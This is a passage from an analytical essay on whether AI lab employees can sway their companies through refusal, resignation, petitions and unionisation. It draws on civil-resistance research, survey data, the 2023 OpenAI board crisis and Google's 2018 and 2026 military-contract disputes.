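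Anthropic's October filing also reported that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer's absence will leave a much larger gap than before only if few colleagues understand her project, because any colleague who does can direct her agents instead.

Research judgement may stay scarce longer than coding skill, though not necessarily much longer. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reported that the company cautioned in June that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. In the same research, Anthropic gave its models real work sessions, cut off just before a human researcher took a wrong turn. Its November 2025 model chose a better next step 51% of the time, and by April a newer model did so 64% of the time. Using only sessions in which the human was about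 to go wrong makes the models look better, but this applies to both, so the improvement is still informative.

An engineer who waits for a better moment to refuse may lose leverage as AI becomes able to do more of her work. The Next Web's article also cited an estimate by METR that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold over the twelve months of Ruth's calculation, and a manager who could not spare the engineer in January might hardly need to replace her by December.

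### What Pinckney and Trilling found

If one person's work is so easily replaced, the case for refusing depends on what happens when many people withhold their cooperation. Some supporters of refusal have looked for evidence in politics. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) examines whether civil resistance (organised nonviolent action such as protests and strikes) can stop democratic backsliding. The Horizons Project, where Fefer developed the grid of breaking and binding, conceived and supported the research.

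The two political scientists took a random sample of periods of backsliding, which is better than collecting famous victories. For each period, they recorded what the resistance campaigns and members of four pillars of support did. The sample contained 35 cases between 1991 and 2021, according to *About Non-Cooperation*, a guide to nonviolent methods by the campaign group Free DC.

Among 293 tactics that people in the pillars used, noncooperation succeeded about 67% of the time and verbal protest 33%. Noncooperation here means withdrawing help that the government needs, as civil servants do when they refuse to carry out an order. Verbal and physical protest made up 57% of the tactics, even though protest seldom worked. Pinckney and Trilling concluded that people in a pillar have little effect if they only speak out, and do better if they use their position to stop cooperating.

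The study also compared how campaigners tried to win over a pillar from outside. The pillar moved towards democracy about 39% of the time when they relied mainly on quiet outreach, such as private conversations and building relationships. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign at all.

The 39% measures how often outreach changed the loyalty of people in a pillar, whereas the 67% and 33% measure how well those people's own tactics worked, so it doesn't belong between them in a ranking. If the 39% is relevant to AI labs, it is relevant to outsiders who want lab staff to object, not to Ruth as she tries to persuade her manager. Those outsiders might persuade more engineers over dinner than by publicly shaming them into quitting.

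The gap between 67% and 33% also doesn't show that refusing work is twice as effective as resigning publicly. Free DC illustrates noncooperation with a list of 198 nonviolent methods by Gene Sharp, a theorist of civil resistance. Sharp classifies selective strikes, "strike by resignation" and deliberate inefficiency as noncooperation. By that classification, Ruth would be withdrawing cooperation whether she refused the project, joined a mass resignation or secretly worked badly. A public resignation combines noncooperation with verbal protest, so it is hard to separate from refusal in the study's figures. The figures are less encouraging for an employee who signs a petition and then goes back to the training run.

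### From 35 governments to one company

The 293 tactics come from only 35 cases, more than eight per case on average. Tactics used in the same country during the same crisis tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A handful of governments that happened to back down could account for much of the difference in success between noncooperation and protest.

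Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* credits Pinckney and Trilling with finding that the chance of stopping backsliding is 7.5% without a civil resistance movement and 51.7% with one. No count of 35 or fewer cases can produce 7.5%, so these are presumably estimates from a statistical model. They support the idea that organised resistance is associated with success, but they are much less exact than they look.

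The study also shows only that noncooperation and success went together, and campaigns that were already succeeding may sometimes have drawn the defections. Waging Nonviolence points out that people decide whether to defect partly by guessing what others will do. Some defect because a government already looks weak, and police officers are more willing to refuse orders from a president who seems likely to fall. If that explains much of the 67%, an engineer who refuses to work for a strong and popular chief executive shouldn't expect the same odds.

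The study is about elected governments, and many of the people who broke with them apparently risked their careers and friendships rather than prison. Lab staff risk much the same, and could also lose their shares. This weakens critics' objection to the comparison, which is that opponents of an authoritarian ruler face violence, whereas the worst an AI lab can do is fire someone.

The more serious difference is that Ruth's company can recruit an engineer from another lab, while a government can't replace its pillars. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Resisting Authoritarianism* traces the idea of pillars to Robert Helvey, an adviser to the Burmese democracy movement in the 1990s, who listed nine. They supply a government with tax revenue, administrative skill and moral authority. If a country's bishops withdraw their blessing, for example, the president can't recruit replacements from a neighbouring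 country.

Even if an entire group withdraws its support, that may not be enough to force change. In Myanmar in 2007, Buddhist monks refused to accept offerings from the ruling generals, which denied the generals a source of religious legitimacy. Few other groups defected, and the generals suppressed the uprising. At a lab, the nearest equivalent might be a safety team that stopped work while the engineers who train and sell the models carried on. The company would lose some respectability, but it could keep training models.

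Success also achieves less at an AI lab. A campaign that stops a government from rigging the courts has solved the problem in that country, but a lab that abandons a training run may only fall behind, and its rivals may train something similar a few months later. The 67% figure is therefore best read as weak support for the claim that withdrawing something an institution needs tends to work better than complaining to it. The study has no evidence on whether a lab needs what Ruth can withdraw.

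### How many people would join her

The best survey of how AI staff might act on an objection is now six years old. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports what US AI professionals told Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about work for the Department of Defense. The survey followed well-publicised protests, including one by Microsoft employees who urged the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a military cloud-computing project. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in October 2019.

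The researchers found about 4,000 people through LinkedIn, emailed them between March and May 2020 and got 160 replies (4%). Fewer than a quarter of respondents felt negative about working on AI projects that the department funded. The researchers also described one of several imaginary contracts to each respondent and asked what they would do if their employer bid for it.

Across all the contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The least popular responses were resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and publicly criticising the bid.

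Willingness to do the work depended heavily on its purpose. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing. Of those who read about giving US soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat, only 42% were willing, and the most common response was to avoid the work. But only 19 people read about the headsets, so 42% is eight people.

For someone in Ruth's position, the most discouraging result is that volunteers outnumbered avoiders by nearly two to one overall. Even for the combat headsets, which a majority were unwilling to work on, a manager could have staffed a small team from the rest. Avoiding a project is also easier than refusing it, because an employee can ask for other work without mentioning the objection. Some of the 20% would probably have done that, so fewer may have been prepared to tell a manager that the work was wrong.

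Many respondents wouldn't have known there was anything to refuse, since only 17% said they always knew who was paying for their projects. Engineers on a large training run may similarly not know which customers or later projects it will serve, so a company can avoid some refusals by telling people less.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to AI labs in 2026. Only 4% of the people surveyed replied, and they may have differed from the rest. People who say they would avoid a project also don't always do so when a manager asks. Most respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and the question was about military contracts, which many people approve of. Someone who is happy to work for an army might still refuse to build a system that she thinks could kill everyone. But CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared the finding with another survey in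 which most tech professionals were also comfortable with defence work, so the general willingness was not a fluke of one sample.

In 2023, David Gray Widder and colleagues studied a wider range of objections in *It's about power*, for which they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. These ranged from minor bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even engineers with a fairly strong position at work often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, because of their own insecurity or their employer's incentives. The researchers concluded that helping engineers notice ethical problems was not enough, and that engineers needed collective power to act on them.

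Both studies predate the arguments of 2026, and the more recent evidence is mostly signatures. Hundreds of lab employees signed the July petition, which expressed concern about the pace of AI. Ruth would get much more use out of a survey on whether the same people would refuse an assignment, and whether they would still refuse if only four colleagues joined them.

### The threat that worked

A threat to quit by almost all of OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, employees were signing a letter that told the board to reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a new AI group and said it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal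 for Altman to return, with a largely new board.

Nobody had to miss a day's work. The board could have coped with losing one engineer, or even fifty, for 4.8 months, but it could not replace nine-tenths of the staff. The episode confirms the calculation's logic that an objection becomes hard to absorb when the company would have to replace nearly everybody at once.

The threat was also believable because employees had little to lose by carrying it out. Ruth's case is different, since the shares she loses by resigning help persuade strangers that she is sincere. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's employees could move straight to another paid job. Staying under the old board, on the other hand, might have cost them a lot of money. Investors were planning to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt.

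The employees wanted their chief executive back and were not objecting on safety grounds. If they didn't get him, they planned to carry on with much the same research at Microsoft, so they were threatening the organisation but not the work. Colleagues of Ruth's who wanted to stop a training run could not make that threat so easily, because most employers who could match their pay would want them to train something similar.

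Their demand would also be harder to grant. OpenAI's board could reverse its decision in an evening without hurting the company's business. A chief executive who cancelled the next model would give up revenue and perhaps fall behind competitors, and investors would strongly resist. A narrower demand, such as testing the controls before Ruth's research model begins training, would be closer to what OpenAI's employees won, because the company could agree to it without abandoning its plans.

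Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter calling for his return. Employees used the strongest collective threat in the industry's history against a board that had the formal power to halt OpenAI's work if it judged that work unsafe, and the board gave way.

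## Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice fought the company over AI work for the US Department of Defense. In 2018 Google gave up the contract they opposed, but in 2026 it signed a broader one and kept it. Staff petitioned and resigned both times, so the two disputes allow a closer comparison of these methods than cases from unrelated companies do, although Google and American politics both changed a lot in between.

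### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and Google supplied software that recognised objects in the video. Google told staff the contract was worth $9 million. According to internal emails that later reached the press, it was worth at least $15 million, and Google hoped for $250 million a year.

Early in 2018, before most employees had heard of Maven, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, had listened to the engineers' objections and said Google would postpone the feature. Another of Bloomberg's sources said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope.

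The engineers, who became known as the Group of Nine, are a clear example of quiet refusal in the industry. They stayed at Google and told their superiors why they objected, and outsiders heard nothing for months. There are no reports that Google fired any of them. They were also influential, and Google could not easily replace them.

Opposition to Maven itself spread more openly. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, and many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill. The press revealed Google's role in March. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract, and about 4,000 eventually signed. About a dozen people had resigned by mid-May. On 1 June Diane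 Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March.

The engineers' refusal apparently persuaded Google to postpone the air gap before any public campaign began, so it was probably the main reason for that decision. The decision on Maven came after the refusal, the petition, the press coverage and the resignations, and nobody can separate their effects. Bloomberg called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests. Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company, which suggests that executives were worried about more than lost work. Google lost very little labour when a dozen employees resigned, but the resignations gave reporters a new story six weeks after the petition.

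A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the $10 billion military cloud contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. An air gap would have helped it get such certifications. The nine engineers may therefore have helped keep Google out of a much larger contract than Maven, though Google might not have finished the air gap in time anyway.

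The Pentagon still continued Maven with other contractors. Google later returned to military work, winning a share of JEDI's successor in 2022. It also eventually built an air-gapped cloud, so the engineers had only delayed that feature.

Clarifai, a small AI company in New York, also worked on Maven. An employee, Liz O'Sullivan, asked the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to promise that the company would not help build autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Zeiler told staff that Clarifai's technology would probably contribute to such weapons one day. O'Sullivan resigned in January 2019 and explained why in an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union. She later campaigned against autonomous weapons, but Clarifai kept its military business. Zeiler had already rejected her request, and he faced no protest on the scale of the thousands of signatures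 that Pichai had received.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Google's staff therefore knew what might happen to their employer if it refused.

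| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google drops the pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI principles |
| 27 April 2026 | The press reports a letter in which about 600 employees ask Pichai to refuse classified military work |
| 27–28 April | News emerges that Google has signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon |
| 5 May | Union members at Google DeepMind in London announce a bid for recognition |
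| 18 May | René Mayrhofer, a Google director, tells colleagues he is resigning over the agreement |
| 20 May | Google declines to recognise the unions voluntarily but offers talks |
| 9 June | Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind, and in July he publishes his reasons |
| 20 October | Sofia Liguori resigns from Google DeepMind with a public letter |
| Early November | Google says it will not enforce a lifelong ban on criticism against people who leave |
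| 12 November | The unions apply to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee |

More than 18 signatories of the April letter held senior posts, including some vice presidents. Quartz (2026) reported that the signatories also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* quotes their argument that the "only way to guarantee" that Google avoided harmful uses was to reject all classified work. They demanded this because Google can't easily monitor what a customer does on a secret network.

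The letter became public about a day before the agreement did, so it had almost no chance of influencing the terms. One DeepMind researcher estimated that it had around a thousand signatures a week later. The same researcher told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that many employees still hadn't heard of the agreement because Google had never clearly told them about it.

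Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow this wording. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. The objectors did not stop the agreement, and apparently did not get any binding limits added to it.

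### Turner's attempt to recruit one indispensable person

Turner had spent months trying to prevent this. He began in January 2026 by opposing Google's sales to US immigration enforcement, and turned his attention to the Pentagon in February, when it threatened Anthropic. He thought executives wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but would care a great deal if a few hard-to-replace people did. He thought Jeff Dean alone might be enough, since Dean was Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on Gemini, its main AI model.

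A small group also had a tactical advantage. Turner expected that if a dozen senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the rest would lose confidence once a few accepted. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in 2023 because almost everyone signed the same letter within days. Turner had no hope of that at a company as large as Google.

He collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, and persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some defence officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because staff had signed the brief and partly because the company had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest. They worried that Google might back out again, but the Pentagon and Google still reached an agreement.

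Turner then used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Its contract terms ruled out targeting without human control and the profiling of whole populations, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person review body to advise on contracts. Pichai could overrule it, but Google would have to report any such decisions to its AI staff once a year. Turner gave the cloud business two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days, so that executives couldn't dismiss the plan as a way of blocking all military sales.

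Turner discussed his ideas with Dean over lunch in March and sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, in April. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer, he writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He learned of the agreement from a group chat at 11:45 one night and found he could no longer do his work. He left on 9 June without another job.

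In his July essay, Turner held senior figures responsible as well as the executives who signed the contract. Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge obliged them to leave once Google had given up control over how the military used its AI, or at least to explain publicly why the pledge didn't require this. He believed Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to resign, but guessed that he hadn't done so, because otherwise the contract would have contained some binding limits.

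That guess is weaker than the rest of the argument. Pichai might have rejected a threat from Dean. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he proposed, so Dean would have had to persuade Google to give up the contract altogether, at a time when the government was punishing a rival for doing so. Nobody outside Google can tell whether Pichai would have taken that risk to keep one scientist. But Turner was right that Dean had far more influence than the 600 employees who signed the letter, and Dean would have risked less than most of them, since any rival would have hired him.

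Dean left Google by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. Google kept the agreement. His departure isn't a fair test of Turner's idea, because executives can respond to a threat by changing a decision. Dean left three months after they had made the decision and, as far as outsiders know, asked for nothing.

Turner called the agreement "Shameful" on X in April, while he still worked at Google. Another DeepMind scientist, Andreas Kirsch, told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed" of it, and he was still employed when Turner published his essay. Neither man lost his job over these remarks, but Google has treated other critics more harshly. It fired about fifty people over the 2024 Nimbus sit-ins, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* describes a DeepMind engineer who is suing over a dismissal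 that followed internal protests.

### Mayrhofer and Liguori

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android system, announced his resignation in a farewell note dated 18 May. He also refused some work, writing that until his notice ended in August he would "immediately disconnect" from any AI work that the Pentagon agreement might cover. Business Insider obtained the note for *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and Mayrhofer later published it on his blog.

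Refusing work during a notice period is much safer than refusing it in the middle of a career. Google could have sent Mayrhofer home early, but it couldn't threaten to fire him from a job he had already quit. He also had a permanent university post in Austria, and he told Business Insider that he didn't blame colleagues for staying if they depended on their salaries. Most of his work was on Android rather than AI, so he may have had little to refuse.

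Sofia Liguori took longer to leave. She joined Google DeepMind in London in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she became troubled by Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Soon after returning in August 2025, she asked her immediate colleagues in a letter how a team devoted to using AI for good could fail to discuss the contract.

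According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Liguori then asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026 she signed the letter to Pichai.

The day after the Pentagon agreement became known, Liguori stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a "personal sick-out". She apparently did no more work for Google before she resigned on 20 October, almost six months later. She told Breese that trying to change the company from inside had taken too great a mental toll, so she may well have been both ill and protesting.

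Ruth's absence had part of the effect of a refusal, because Google lost her work while she kept her job. But an employee on leave isn't openly declining work, so her manager has no refusal to discuss and, unless she explains, no reason to connect her absence with a military contract. Leave is also temporary. It can give someone like Ruth time to recover and decide what to do, but it doesn't replace telling her manager that she won't do the work.

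Liguori would have had trouble staying and refusing only military work, because her own project had nothing to do with the military. She objected to giving the company a better reputation, and called her work "building the nice face of the devil". Changing teams would not have resolved that objection. Her resignation letter urged colleagues to "stay human", and she gave interviews to The Intercept, the BBC and others.

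### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori broke her contract by speaking, because it had a nondisparagement clause forbidding her to criticise Google publicly for the rest of her life. OpenAI had used departing employees' shares to get them to accept such a clause, but many DeepMind staff in Britain had agreed to theirs when they took the job. Liguori told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

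Her disclosure prompted colleagues to reread their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and a few compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one who thought the clause existed "to basically intimidate people" even if Google could not enforce it. Whistleblowing law would override the clause for a protected disclosure, but probably not for a moral objection to a lawful military contract.

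A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had recently rewritten its contract for new employees so that the ban on criticising it ends when they leave. Existing contracts kept the old wording, but a Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported on 5 November that employees wanted the company to remove the clause from existing contracts, not just promise to ignore it.

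Steinhorn wrote on 1 December, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that Google was "looking to" amend the old contracts retroactively, which means it had not yet done so. An English court might hold the company to its promise if a former employee had relied on it, but few people would want to argue that in court against Google's lawyers. The change also doesn't help critics who stay, because a new employee's contract still restricts what she can say about Google while she works there.

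There is stronger evidence that Liguori changed something than there is for most people who resign publicly. Employees could check her complaint against their own contracts, and Google responded to it within about two weeks. Her influence on the contracts for new employees is less certain, because Google said only that it had changed them "recently" and may have done so before she spoke. It was also easier for Google to let former employees criticise it, which causes some embarrassment, than to end the Pentagon agreement, which would lose it a customer and possibly start a fight with the government. Google made no concessions on the military work, which was the reason she resigned.

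### The campaign for a union

In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind in London voted to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. They want each employee to have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds. They also want Google to end military use of its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body.

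Such a right would remove much of the risk Ruth faces. Her manager could still give the project to somebody else, but he could no longer treat her refusal as a failure to do her job. Quiet refusal would become an ordinary request, rather like asking not to work on a religious holiday. It might also attract less attention, since neither side would have much to fight about.

The union reported that 98% of its members who voted supported the bid. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Nearly everyone who joins a union wants their employer to recognise it, so the 98% gives little indication of how the rest of the staff would vote.

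Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but offered to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service, as Reuters (2026) reported on 20 May. The meetings went badly, and a union official complained that managers had left the matter to human resources, which treated it as "box-ticking". Google said that it had listened to employees on both sides and had acted in good faith from the start.

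On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says that Google would have to respect the result. As of 1 December, staff expected to vote soon, but nobody had announced a date.

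Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May Nolan put the number at around 1,000 staff connected with the London office. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and seems to mean the whole office. Both figures could be right if the application covers only part of the office. The figure of 1,000 is safer for now because WIRED had seen the application, but the committee will have to decide who belongs to the group before anyone votes.

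The difference in group size would not greatly change how many votes the unions need. Steinhorn says a simple majority of votes cast is enough, and organisers hope more than half the staff will vote. If exactly half do, the unions would need 251 votes in a group of 1,000 or 301 in a group of 1,200, so about a quarter of the staff could win recognition for everyone. That would be enough to get Google to negotiate, but managers would know that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for the unions, and might doubt that the unions could organise an effective strike.

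Winning the ballot might not give employees a right to refuse work either. Management argues that they can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, which is close to the legal minimum for a recognised union. Unite the Union also asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which covers Google's wider British business. The organisers hope that the prospect of losing researchers will persuade Google to discuss more.

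They may have some reason for this hope. Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" in opposing the union, especially since Liguori's disclosures, and that the company worries about losing staff it can't easily replace. Those employees support the union, so they have reason to describe their position as strong. Google also agreed in November to let Prospect, a different union, recruit in its British offices. But *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement doesn't show that Google has become friendlier to unions.

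### Why the outcomes differed

| What employees did | What the company did afterwards | How likely the action was to have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers refused to build the air gap, early 2018 | Google postponed it or reduced its scope | Very likely |
| About 4,000 petitioned and about a dozen resigned over Maven, spring 2018 | Google let the contract expire | Likely, but nobody can separate the two |
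| O'Sullivan resigned from Clarifai, January 2019 | Clarifai kept its military work | No visible effect |
| About 600 petitioned and Turner offered an alternative, spring 2026 | Google signed the Pentagon agreement | No visible effect on the terms |
| Mayrhofer, Turner and Liguori resigned, May to October 2026 | Google kept the agreement | No visible effect on the agreement |
| Liguori disclosed the lifelong ban on criticism, autumn 2026 | Google promised not to enforce it against leavers | Likely |

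The protests of 2026 were much smaller than those of 2018, so this table doesn't show that petitions and resignations stopped working after 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, and the 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were nearly 5% of them. By 2026 it had about 190,000, so even a thousand signatures would be only about 0.5%. In July, Turner knew of just one other person who had left over the Pentagon agreement. The executives who gave way in 2018 might have ignored a protest a tenth of the size.

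Several things may explain the low numbers. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune she thought the company had learned from that dispute. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had also weakened employees' position. The Nimbus dismissals probably made some people more cautious, although signing a letter is much less risky than occupying an office.

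Employees won the Maven dispute in the spring of 2018 without a public promise to hold Google to, because the company wrote its AI principles in response to their protest. The later revision of those principles meant that objectors in 2026 could not accuse Google of breaking a promise either, but this is a less convincing explanation for the different outcome than it first appears. The revision is better evidence that Google's leaders had decided they wanted to be free to do military work more than a year before the Pentagon agreement, whereas executives were still undecided during the Maven protest.

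The political climate probably mattered more, although the same president, Donald Trump, was in office during both disputes. In 2018 Google lost a small contract by withdrawing from Maven and could still bid for others. When it signed its 2026 agreement, the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Google could also argue that refusing would not have deprived the Pentagon of AI, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. But fear of punishment can't fully explain Google's agreement, since OpenAI also signed one and seems to have obtained somewhat stronger limits.

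Turner acknowledges that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, so the company may still limit its military work on ethical grounds. Reviewers can judge a drone contract in advance because the use is obvious, but they can't do this when a customer may use a general-purpose model for anything lawful without disclosing how.

The same change has made it harder for engineers to refuse. In 2018 the military needed an air gap, and nine people could refuse to build it while carrying on with the rest of their work. The 2026 agreement covers Gemini, which Google also sells to schools and offices. An engineer who makes Gemini better at planning a delivery route may also make it better at planning an air strike. To withhold her work from the Pentagon, she has to stop improving Gemini for everyone, and her manager can fairly say she has stopped doing her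 job. A contractual right to refuse military projects wouldn't help her much if the company's main product counts as a military project.

Union organisers seem to have recognised this. Their campaign plans include "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini, according to Nolan. Several hundred people striking together would withhold far more work than the nine engineers did. But Liguori, who supports the idea, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."
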